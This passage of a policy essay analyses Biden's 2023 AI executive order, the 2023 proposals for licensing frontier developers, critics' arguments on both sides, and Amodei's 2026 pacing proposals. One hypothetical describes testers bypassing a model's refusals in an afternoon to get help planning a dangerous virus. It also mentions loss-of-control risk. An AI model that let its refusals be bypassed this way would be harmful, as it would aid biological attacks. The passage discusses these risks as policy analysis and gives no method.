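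In June he told the Washington AI Network that the Act "compels" companies to hand over detailed safety information, but in December, at CSIS, he spoke of "a light touch" and "no AI regulation". The White House had claimed more at the signing, in a fact sheet that promised "the most sweeping actions ever taken" to protect Americans from AI's risks (reproduced in Keegan 2023, *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address*).

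The milder words are accurate for NIST and the AI Safety Institute, which could not compel anyone, but wrong for section 4.2. A company that must send the government its test results is regulated in the ordinary sense of the word. Chilson (2024) made this point in testimony critical of the order, saying that it imposed "new obligations on private companies". The New Atlantis' *A President's Council On Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also said that Biden was using the Defense Production Act to regulate an emerging technology, though it acknowledged that the order stopped short of the most aggressive proposals.

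"Light touch" is easier to defend, because a duty to report is much less intrusive than a licence. Buchanan's audience may explain some of the difference in wording. Trump had won the election by December, his party's platform promised to revoke the order, and Buchanan was trying to persuade the incoming team to keep what it could.

His earlier remarks erred the other way, by overstating what the order required. He told the Washington AI Network that it held companies accountable for "actually doing the safety tests", and described its message as "you need to make sure what you're developing is safe". Section 4.2 did not require companies to run safety tests or to make sure their systems were safe. In the autumn of 2024, he told Scripps News that Biden wanted AI systems to be "safe and secure before they're released to the public", which reporting could encourage but not ensure.

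### A foundation for the next administration

Buchanan expected the most important systems to come after Biden left office. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, he thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) In early 2025, he told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that the Biden administration had been "building a foundation" for something its successors would have to address.

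Klein was frustrated that officials told him perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, but gave vague answers when he asked what to do about it. As he understood Buchanan, almost everything the administration had done was voluntary, apart from asking companies to share safety data. Klein asked why nobody could say what the government should do about such an important technology, except perhaps restrict chip exports. He wondered whether officials lacked imagination or whether it was too early.

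Buchanan replied that officials needed some humility and had to understand what they were doing before they did it. There was no contradiction in expecting powerful AI soon and not having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He made an exception for the chip controls because they were a good idea on almost any view of the future and gained time. The AI Safety Institute would help whoever governed next decide how much regulation was needed. In a later discussion with ChinaTalk about how AI might reorganise the intelligence agencies, he said the technology "wasn't there" in 2023 and 2024.

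This is a reasonable answer to anyone demanding a detailed plan, since a licensing scheme designed around the models of 2023 might have tested for the wrong things. But Klein's complaint was about more than missing details, and the drafters could have prepared for several futures without predicting which would come. For instance, the order told officials to collect test results, and the drafters could have listed which results would lead them to ask Congress for power to stop a release, but they didn't. If a licensing agency takes years to build and the systems that might need one are two or three years away, laying the foundation includes planning the agency.

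Buchanan told ChinaTalk that if the country did not use the time gained from the chip controls, "we get zero points". It is fair to judge the reporting duty the same way, because the duty would be useful later only if the next administration kept it and acted on what it learned. At CSIS on 9 December 2024, Buchanan predicted far more continuity than change. Trump revoked the order 42 days later, though the AI Safety Institute survived under a new name.

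## The case for licensing frontier developers

In the six months before Biden signed the order, OpenAI's chief executive, Microsoft, two senators and a group of 24 researchers and lawyers all proposed some form of licence for the most powerful models. They disagreed about which models needed one, and only some had worked out how a regulator would decide.

### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman of OpenAI made the idea famous at a Senate hearing on 16 May. He proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). The law firm Pillsbury noted that senators of both parties, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. AIwire (2023) reported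 that week that some experts applauded Altman's idea while others treated it with disdain.

The licence Altman proposed was narrower than it sounded. Later that month, OpenAI called in *Governance of superintelligence* for strict oversight of future systems more powerful than any existing technology. It wanted companies and open-source projects below a high threshold to be exempt from "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, which implied that its own 2023 products did not need a licence.

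Microsoft endorsed Altman's call in a policy paper, *Governing AI*, and proposed a second licence for the data centres where developers train and run such models. It also asked for a modest executive order, under which companies selling important AI systems to the government would declare that they followed NIST's guide to AI risk, but it looked to Congress for the licence itself. Its president, Brad Smith, told senators in September that the risks were too important to leave to self-regulation (Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*). On 26 October, the day Biden went through the order with his aides, Microsoft (2023) still supported licences for frontier models, this time as a coordinated global system.

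*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), made the most careful proposal in July. Several authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at universities and research institutes, though being listed did not commit an author to every claim. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a much shorter framework. The text in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) has one paragraph on licensing.

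| Proposal | Who would need permission, and for what | From whom | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Developers above a threshold of capability, to build and release models | A new US or global agency | Meeting safety standards and passing tests |
| OpenAI | Projects approaching superintelligence | An international authority | Inspections, audits, and limits on release |
| Microsoft | Developers of "highly capable" models, to train and release them; operators of AI data centres | A new regulator | Notice of large training runs, risk assessments, outside testing, and monitoring after release |
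| Anderljung and colleagues | Frontier developers, to release a model widely and possibly to train it | An agency they did not choose | Meeting safety standards, including security against theft |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | Companies developing models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | An independent oversight body | Risk management, testing before release, controls on data, and reports of incidents |

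The senators' proposal was the broadest, since it would have covered a model already on sale and many systems that are not frontier models. It was also the vaguest, since it required companies to "register" in one sentence, referred to licensing requirements in the next, and gave no grounds for refusing an applicant. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

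### One licence from start to finish

Together, these proposals cover most of the steps in a licensing process, though none describes a complete one. Suppose Congress had adopted them and Tamarack wants to train a model above the threshold.

Tamarack first applies for a licence to develop the model. It notifies the regulator of the training run, shows how it will protect the weights from theft, sets up a register of safety incidents and submits an assessment of what the model may be able to do. The data centre it uses also needs a licence. A rival trying to avoid the regulator would therefore struggle to rent enough chips, because no licensed operator could knowingly supply them. The regulator can refuse Tamarack a licence at this stage for poor security, before there is a model to test.

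Training may take months. Tamarack pauses at agreed checkpoints to test the partly trained model, and when training ends it runs a full set of tests for dangerous abilities. It then gives outside experts access to the model. Anderljung and colleagues wanted these experts to have enough time, money and information to attack the model as real users might, because a shallow audit can give false assurance. The oversight body in the senators' framework could also audit the company, for instance to check whether it had run the tests it described.

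The regulator now has to turn the results into a decision. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four possible outcomes, with an example of each:

- A chatbot can answer elementary-school questions about biology and some high-school ones. Tamarack may release it without special restrictions.
- An assistant reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas of its own. The tests find no severe danger but leave real doubt. Tamarack may release it, but has to watch it closely, perhaps for 12 months, and keep the weights from risky recipients.
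- An assistant helps to design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them. Tamarack may release it only with strong safeguards, such as checking customers' identities and limiting how they can retrain the model.
- An assistant can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture without human help. If safeguards cannot reliably contain the danger, Tamarack may not release it, and should consider deleting it.

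After receiving the licence, Tamarack would carry out a lighter assessment every few months, because users often find abilities that testers missed. If the new results were bad enough, the regulator could withdraw the licence, and Tamarack would switch the service off.

That last step works only while the model stays on Tamarack's servers. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and withdrawing the licence will not remove those copies. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues thought developers should not publish weights until doing so appeared safe enough.

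### Why permission should come first

Most product law works after the fact. A company sells something that injures people, and a court or regulator then makes the company pay. This can work tolerably well when the harm is limited and the company can afford the damages. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, neither would be true. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate the development only of models capable of "such serious harms that ex post [after-the-fact] remedies will be insufficient".

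The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" gives three reasons for expecting trouble with frontier models in particular. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to make a released model reliably refuse harmful requests, and models spread quickly through publication, theft or imitation. Because a thief can take a model before its developer has decided what to do with it, the paper considers licensing development as well as release.

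Licensing also moves the burden of proof to the developer. This matters mainly when tests don't clearly show whether a model is safe or dangerous. Under a licence, Tamarack would then have to wait, or accept restrictions, until it could show that the danger was low enough. Advocates can reasonably argue that the developer is best placed to do this work, because it has the model, the engineers and the money.

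The same rule will delay some safe models because their makers cannot yet prove they are safe. Such delays can do permanent harm too, for instance if a patient dies before a model helps find a drug. The argument for licensing is therefore much stronger for a few models with potentially catastrophic abilities than for AI in general.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a licence was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that no broadly capable model yet appeared to have abilities dangerous enough to justify one. They suggested that, for the time being, governments encourage safety standards and consider getting better information about what developers were doing.

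That is close to what the order did three months later. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also resembles the paper's definition of frontier AI. It includes three of the paper's four examples of dangerous abilities, omitting only persuasive disinformation. The paper even gives 10²⁶ operations as an example of a compute threshold.

This does not prove that the drafters copied the paper, but the number was public by July, so they need not have got it from RAND. The order also does not include everything RAND's president wanted. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, quotes Matheny's testimony to senators that "we need a licensing regime". The drafters of section 4 adopted much of the licensing advocates' account of the danger but did not require a licence.

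### Objections and replies

The objection that spread fastest was that licensing would protect the companies asking for it. A firm like OpenAI can hire lawyers and testers more easily than a newcomer can, and Microsoft wanted the government to license the kind of data centre it rents out. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that licences might concentrate power in the companies that held them, and that a regulator that lacked expertise might come to depend on the industry.

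Their answer was to limit licences to very expensive models, subsidise smaller applicants and enforce competition law. Microsoft added that developers could choose from several licensed data centres or build their own. A high threshold protects most small companies, but a newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI would eventually have to cross it, probably when a delay would hurt it most. A self-interested company can propose a good rule, so the proposal should be judged by whether others can realistically meet it rather than by its advocates' motives.

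The weakness of the tests is a harder problem for advocates, and it was the drafters' best reason for not licensing. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that nobody had a robust, comprehensive set of evaluations. Advocates could reply that doubt about a model's safety is exactly why its developer should have to wait. But if the regulator cannot say what evidence would resolve that doubt, the developer may wait indefinitely.

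Limited funding makes this worse. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a 2026 argument for compulsory vetting, complains of a budget of only $15 million for the body that tests models for the government, by then called CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could proceed. The 1938 drug law had a similar default. Such a default protects companies from a slow regulator, but it also lets models through unexamined when the regulator is overworked.

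Licensing would probably hurt open models, usually meaning models with published weights. Researchers and small companies depend on these models, partly because they can study and adapt the weights without asking anyone. A publisher of weights could not meet several of the licensing conditions, because it cannot check every user's identity, monitor every use or recall the model. Smith acknowledged in his testimony that Congress would have to consider the effect on open-source models. Open developers below the threshold would be unaffected. Licensing is partly meant to restrict those above it, so someone who thinks published frontier weights are safe, or that secrecy is more dangerous, has good reason to reject it.

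Enforcement is another problem. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective, partly because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that their own scheme relied on frontier models remaining expensive. They wrote that if millions of people could build one, governments might do better to regulate uses and strengthen defences. They suggested lowering the compute threshold over time to account for better algorithms, but that would mean more applicants and more places to inspect.

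Foreign developers would be another gap. A rule covering every model offered to Americans would give companies little reason to move abroad, since they would still want American customers. It would do much less to stop a foreign group from posting its weights online. Licensing cannot permanently prevent the most advanced models from spreading, but it can slow their spread, and the delay may be very valuable if defenders use the time.

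Some of these difficulties come from licensing each model. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies that develop frontier models rather than the models themselves. American law often takes this approach in insurance and financial services. A regulator could then examine Tamarack's security and management without deciding whether each new model was covered.

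### A registry instead

In July 2023, Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed a milder measure than licensing with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. They argued that the public could not tell who was responsible for the benefits and risks of large models, so the government should begin by collecting basic information through a simple registration process (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*). The following year, Hadfield developed the idea with McKernon, Glasser and others in *AI model registries*, which proposed requiring developers to enter a qualifying model in a central government database before releasing it to the public.

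A registration requirement is halfway to a licence because the developer must complete a legal step before release, but nobody decides whether the model is safe. Tamarack would have to register its model, and could then release it whatever the entry contained. A regulator would still know which models existed and whom to contact about them, and Congress could later add conditions to the register without designing a new system.

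Biden's order required more information than a simple registry would have, and earlier. But the reports went to the Commerce Department, so they did little to inform the public, whose ignorance had worried Hadfield and her co-authors. The order also did not make release conditional on reporting. Unlike the order, a registry created by Congress would have survived a change of president.

### Licensing after 2023

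In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have required developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers that released a system without taking part would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill was tougher than a registry but weaker than the licence the senators had proposed two years earlier, because developers would have had to take the tests but not pass them. Congress had not adopted a licensing system when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, began asking for stronger government powers in 2026.

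In a June essay, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on measures such as transparency laws because nothing stronger seemed possible. He now thought these measures were not enough, and cited the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that the danger was real. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In its accompanying *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic said the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but should not have overly broad powers. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend one of Anthropic's models without any licensing law.

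By September, the argument had moved from checking models to slowing how fast companies improved them, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The legislative plan followed in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the plan's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government be able to block training or releases, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

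The closest comparison may be American merger law, under which companies planning a large merger notify the government, wait, and go ahead unless officials object. If the government can block a training run but developers don't need permission for every run, the government still bears much of the burden of proof that a licence would put on the developer. The compulsory wait would at least give officials time to make their case, which Biden's order did not.

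David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would come to control its own regulator. In September he had told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, but some responses were more favorable. AIAIAI.FYI reports that leaders of several rival companies called for limits on the same day, and that OpenAI's leaders said labs should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems.

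Sacks's charge needs a more specific answer than Amodei's good intentions. A compulsory wait would slow Anthropic whenever it had the newest model, but a wait that slowed every company equally would also help keep the leader ahead. Much would depend on who designed the tests and whether a smaller rival could afford to pass them. But a government that could block Anthropic's own training would have more power over the company than it has under voluntary agreements.

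Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Sacks's suspicion of Amodei but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Writing about the September essay, Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and treats this as a reason not to let the industry police itself.

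## The case that the order went too far

Other critics thought even a duty to report went too far. They made their case most fully on 21 March 2024, before a House subcommittee led by Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina. The Republicans' three witnesses came from groups that favour light regulation: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. Chilson had been chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The Democrats' witness, Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings, defended the order.

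The House Oversight Committee's hearing transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), shows more agreement between the two sides than its title suggests. Mace welcomed the parts of the order that would strengthen the government's AI workforce and help it buy from private companies. Chilson wrote that the order was on its "strongest legal and policy grounds" where it told the government to manage its own use of AI. Thierer's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, written for the R Street Institute on the day of the signing, welcomed easier visas for skilled workers and did not object to agencies using NIST's voluntary guide. Senator Cruz, who made a similar case that July, wanted narrow laws against particular abuses, such as fake explicit images of real people.

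The critics therefore objected mainly to the duty the order imposed on private companies. They also argued that Biden had misused the Defense Production Act, but most of their policy objections would have applied equally if Congress had imposed it.

### Regulating before anyone knew the problem

Days after the signing, Steven Sinofsky, who used to run Microsoft's Windows business, made this argument in Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. He asked readers to imagine officials in the 1970s limiting the speed of microprocessors because they feared machines that could outdo people at arithmetic. Such a rule would have prevented inventions that nobody had yet thought of.

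Sinofsky's better evidence came from his own career. Microsoft began its big security programme, Trustworthy Computing, when the personal computer was about 20 years old and engineers knew how it failed. If a regulator had required software companies to send out security patches in 1990, the companies would have lacked the network connections and testing tools to do it reliably. Sinofsky thought AI in 2023 was about as mature as the PC had been in 1990.

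Others doubted the dangers themselves. Casado (2023) told a Senate forum in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that people often predicted the end of humanity with "minimal or no data". Cruz called the existential dangers "all theoretical" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*.

This argument is strong against ordering companies to fix problems that nobody understands, but much weaker against section 4.2, which required them to describe what they were building and what their tests had found. The 1970s equivalent would have been making Intel fill in a form about its fastest chips, which seems unlikely to have stopped the personal computer. Sinofsky also complained that nobody had a reliable measure of what AI could do, and collecting test results from several developers is one way to develop such a measure.

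The danger has also become less theoretical since Cruz spoke. In 2024, he named cybersecurity among the risks worth guarding against. By June 2026, Amodei was citing the hacking ability of Anthropic's own model as a reason for stronger government powers.

The critics' main historical evidence was the internet, which Congress and the Clinton administration had largely left unregulated in the 1990s. Thierer pointed out that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American, while it was hard to name one from Europe. Cruz added, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*, that the American economy was about the same size as the EU's in 1993 and was now nearly 50% larger.

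Regulation plausibly explains part of the gap between the technology industries. But Cruz's figure is weak evidence of this, because population growth and exchange rates also affect the size of an economy. Huddleston acknowledged at the hearing that there were "many other factors". Turner Lee offered 5G mobile networks as a counterexample, saying the United States had stood back and then had to catch up with China.

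### What the reporting duty would have cost

The witnesses in March had no official estimate of the burden. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published one that September when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and described them all as "well-resourced". All or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models.

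BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Even at $500 an hour, the whole industry would have spent $2.5 million a year, while the computing for a single leading model could cost around $1 billion.

This estimate was the department's own and may have been too low. Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of large training runs planned for the next six months, and answer its questions within 30 days. The rule listed topics for those questions but let BIS add others. Even at ten times the estimate, though, the cost would have been small for companies of this size.

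A company that ignored the reporting duty risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). At the hearing, Representative William Timmons asked whether the chief executive or the board would go to jail, and none of the witnesses could tell him.

The critics had a stronger case on security. Mace noted that hackers had got into the commerce secretary's email the year before, and she cited a warning by John Villasenor of Brookings that the reports would give foreign adversaries a list of targets. BIS agreed that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act restricts publication of such reports but does not stop spies from stealing them. The proposed rule nevertheless had companies send their first notifications by email.

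However, Mace overstated what companies would have to hand over. She spoke of them sharing their "crown jewel secrets" daily, but BIS proposed quarterly notices, and it wanted to know how companies protected their model weights, not to obtain the weights themselves.

### Large firms and small ones

Cruz argued that rules of this kind protect big companies from competition. Sinofsky agreed, noting that the order gave 29 senior officials a role in AI policy. He thought only a large company could deal with so many departments. He also admitted that he had no idea where the threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from, but guessed that the industry's leaders had supplied it because it would not hinder their own plans.

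The reporting duty, however, fell on the largest developers, and a small company would have faced it only if it tried to catch up with them. Chilson saw the harm there, telling Timmons that a growing company might "limit [itself] artificially" to stay below the threshold. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani also wrote, in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, that some developers might keep their models just under the threshold if reporting proved burdensome. Two months of paperwork is a poor reason to give up a better model, but a company might reasonably worry more about secrecy or about what the government would require next.

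Chilson also said that companies could move abroad. That would have been harder than he suggested, because the proposed rule covered American companies' foreign branches as well as anyone in the United States. But it would not have covered a foreign company working entirely overseas, so the critics were right that some competitors would escape the duty.

### Open models

Chilson cited an open letter from technologists, academics and investors who saw the order as a threat to open-source software. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) explained why open-source projects might struggle to comply with the reporting duty. BIS wanted to know who owned and possessed a model's weights, and how they were protecting them. A project with volunteers in several countries might have no clear owner and nobody responsible for reporting.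 The center accepted that collecting information about the industry was useful, but asked BIS to adjust the rule for open models.

This request was reasonable, although few informal groups of volunteers could have afforded a training run near the threshold. Narayanan and his co-authors, who strongly favour open models and oppose licensing, found that every open model up to October 2023 fell well below it. They thought the order was, on balance, good for openness.

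The bigger threat was the study the order commissioned on whether to restrict open weights. The Abundance Institute (2024) objected that the questions behind it presented a spectrum from closed to open as separate categories, apparently so that officials could treat them differently.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency responsible for the study, reached a conclusion these critics could largely welcome. In a fact sheet that July, NTIA (2024) supported making powerful models' weights widely available, because small companies, researchers and nonprofits could build on them. FedScoop quotes its advice that the government "should not restrict" such models "at this time". The agency wanted officials to monitor the evidence and keep the option of restricting some models later.

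### How far the agencies could go

Besides section 4.2, Chilson objected to how much work the order gave the rest of the government. He counted 136 tasks, including 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. The order's definition of AI widened its potential reach further. The definition came from a 2020 law on government research, where its breadth mattered little to software companies. Sinofsky thought it would cover a 1981 spreadsheet that used share prices to advise its owner when to sell.

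Drawing on his experience at the FTC, Chilson explains well how optional guidance can gain legal force. If a company says it follows a guideline but doesn't, the commission may accuse it of deception. If a company ignores accepted practice and a customer suffers, the commission may call its conduct unfair, as it has after data breaches. A court hearing a negligence case could also use NIST's testing standards to decide how careful a developer should have been.

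Representative Eric Burlison, who had worked in health-care software for 20 years, described another route, through federal money. The government had once made doctors' full Medicare payments depend on their using electronic records that met federal criteria. In his account, many small software companies closed and something close to a duopoly remained, although the government had not banned any product.

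These mechanisms are real, and this is the critics' best argument about the order as a whole. Turner Lee answered that guidance would help companies by telling them what to expect, and it probably would if the agencies agreed with one another. Chilson conceded that many of the tasks were studies or reminders to use powers the agencies already had.

The BIS reporting rule and the rule for cloud companies would have been binding, but both were still proposals when Trump revoked the order. The Department of Homeland Security did finish a rule updating the H-1B visa for skilled workers in December 2024. It had started that work before the order, which told it to continue, and several of the critics wanted easier visas. Chilson's 11 was a count of instructions, so it doesn't measure how many regulations took effect.

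However, BIS didn't need a new rule to demand information. On 26 January 2024, before the permanent reporting system existed, it sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning the largest models.

It is harder to tell whether any of this slowed the industry. At the hearing, almost five months after the signing, the witnesses spoke mostly about what the order could do. None of them named a company that had delayed a model, lost an investor or left the country because of it. American developers released a series of stronger models during 2024, and investment in them grew. A large slowdown is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible, since nobody knows what companies would have done without the order.

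### Contested values

Mace asked the witnesses whether developers should have to give the government all their test results, "even those concerning politics or religion". Turner Lee said yes, especially where the stakes were high. The other three objected. Thierer feared that officials would use the results to pressure companies informally, and Chilson feared that people would stop using AI to say things the government might dislike. Cruz complained about "supposedly-optional" guidance and saw official talk of bias and misinformation as code for "speech police".

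The first reports concerned security, not politics. But BIS's proposed rule kept the order's broad definition of red-teaming, which covered discriminatory outputs, and would have let the bureau ask for other information about safety and reliability. An official could therefore have asked about political bias without changing the rule, but could not have used it to order a company to change a model's answers.

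The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* claimed that the order had already influenced the output of AI models. It blamed the order for left-wing bias in Google's Gemini because a Google paper had cited the order when discussing the company's standards for responsible AI. The citation shows that Google had read the order, but it is not evidence that an official asked for the bias.

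Neither party at the hearing trusted the other with AI. Mace brought up the FBI's handling of Hunter Biden's laptop, while Ayanna Pressley, a Democrat, accused the Trump administration of using AI to identify protesters. The parties agree so little about what counts as bias or disinformation that guidance on those subjects is likely to change when the administration does. That is a good reason to leave those subjects to Congress, but it has little bearing on whether a developer should report that its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

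### From reporting to licensing

The order did not require developers to get permission for anything, so two of its critics described it wrongly. Huddleston told the subcommittee that it signalled a "seek permission first approach". Thierer objected that it treated new AI services as guilty until proven innocent, and had warned on the day of the signing of "bureaucratic permission slips".

These objections were more reasonable as predictions. Narayanan and his co-authors approved of the order's lack of licensing but thought its reporting system might become "a stepping stone" to it. Some advocates of registration hoped for something similar, and the White House had called the July commitments a first step towards binding rules. A government that already knows who is training large models, and has staff to read their reports, would find a licensing system easier to build.

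But the reports could also have shown that a licence was unnecessary. NTIA could have recommended restrictions on open models in its study, but it advised against them. Turning reporting into licensing would also have required a power to refuse permission, which Congress could have declined to grant.

Some opponents of regulation later applied the same argument to a purely voluntary scheme. In May 2026, after Trump refused to sign a draft of his order on advanced AI, Townhall's *America’s Stupidity Crisis* warned that giving federal officials any authority over AI, "even if initially voluntary", would invite them to interfere. The Pelican Institute's *Real Action on Artificial Intelligence* describes earlier rumours that the order would introduce FDA-style approval. The version Trump signed in June expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

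The Commerce Department suspended one of Anthropic's models that same month, more than a year after Biden's reporting duty ended, so officials did not need the duty to stop a model.

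## The case that the order did too little

Most of the people who thought the order was too weak still welcomed it. Scientific American's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start*, from the week of the signing, reports that every expert the magazine consulted called the order a meaningful step forward. They were disappointed that it usually required nothing more once a company had filed its report or an agency had published its guidance.

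People worried about catastrophic risk wanted the government to have the power to stop a dangerous model. Civil rights and consumer groups wanted enforceable rights for people whom AI systems were already harming. One law could in principle do both, and five days before the signing, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, and the youth movement Encode Justice asked congressional leaders for a licensing system like the one Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. Their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), proposed that independent experts check models for bias as well as for loss of human control. The regulator would refuse permission unless the developer could show that its system was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable".

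### A model with alarming results

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had urged senators to set up something like the FDA's approval process for AI, concluded from the White House's fact sheet that a company could release a product with clear risks as long as it told the government about them. "Paperwork alone is not enough," he wrote in *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI*, before he had read the order itself. The full text confirmed his conclusion. In *On the Executive Order*, a close reading of the whole document, Mowshowitz wrote that developers above the threshold had to report their training and safety precautions but could do what they wanted.

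Suppose Tamarack finishes training a model above the threshold in the spring of 2024, before NIST has written its guidance. Its testers ask volunteers with no laboratory training to plan how to produce a dangerous virus. With the model's help, several write plans that a virologist thinks might work. The model refuses direct requests, but the testers bypass the refusals in an afternoon.

Tamarack has to send these results to the Commerce Department and describe what it has done about them. It adds a filter, which blocks about half of the testers' requests. The order set no minimum standard for such measures, as an op-ed in DC Journal pointed out, so Tamarack decides for itself whether half is enough. It doesn't have to wait for the department's reply or let an outsider check the filter, and it releases the model the following week.

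Officials could call the chief executive or alert the White House, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo seemed to promise more. The day after the signing, she said on CNBC that the reports would "allow us to judge whether that's enough" and that her department would hold companies accountable, but the order did not say what would happen if she judged that it wasn't enough.

Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, put that question to several experts. Helen Toner, of the Georgetown research centre that Matheny had founded, said it was "totally unclear". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to block the release or even have the model deleted. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force and the Army, thought that would be "a stretch". If Hammond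 was right, the power to stop Tamarack came from that Act, and the company would have had no warning of when officials might use it.

Tamarack at least looked for the danger. A rival that ran no biological tests could have sent a shorter and more reassuring report about an equally dangerous model, so the more careful company would have attracted more scrutiny. Some of the order's supporters did not notice that it left testing optional. Robert Weissman, in Public Citizen's *Biden’s New Executive Order Is a Commendable First Step In Regulating AI*, praised it for putting "affirmative duties on companies to test the safety of their products". The White House had encouraged that reading by promising in its fact sheet that the measures would ensure models were safe before their release.

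The op-ed made the same criticism of the rules for cloud companies, which would have had to report foreign customers but could still have sold to them. The United Arab Emirates had trained Falcon 180B, then one of the most powerful open models, on computers rented from Amazon, and the op-ed warned that China or Iran might train the next one the same way. American sanctions already barred most such sales to Iran, but the warning about China was reasonable.

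Mowshowitz's *Reactions to the Executive Order* describes the mood among people worried about AI as "cautious optimism", although the order mentioned neither licensing nor liability. Mowshowitz himself thought that anyone who wanted AI regulation within a few years should prefer the order to no order, but he saw a risk that people would mistake it for real action and that it would "crowd out" something better. There is little sign that it did. Congress passed no law on frontier models during the rest of Biden's term, but it had not been close to passing one before the order.

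### Harm from systems already in use

Civil rights groups were mostly thinking of systems far too small to meet the reporting threshold. Keegan and colleagues at the news site The Markup annotated the White House's fact sheet with examples. Landlords' screening software was often inaccurate, and Latino applicants were at particular risk of false matches because they tend to have fewer unique surnames. A New Jersey police department used software to predict where crimes would happen, but less than 1% of its predictions matched a reported crime.

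The order directed the housing department to write guidance on tenant screening, but it gave tenants turned away because of a false match no claim against the landlord or the software company. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, thought the order fell short on redress, meaning penalties when AI harms marginalised people, according to CNBC's *Biden’s AI order didn’t go far enough to address fairness* (2023). Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called the order a real step forward but said "we must not allow it to be the only step".

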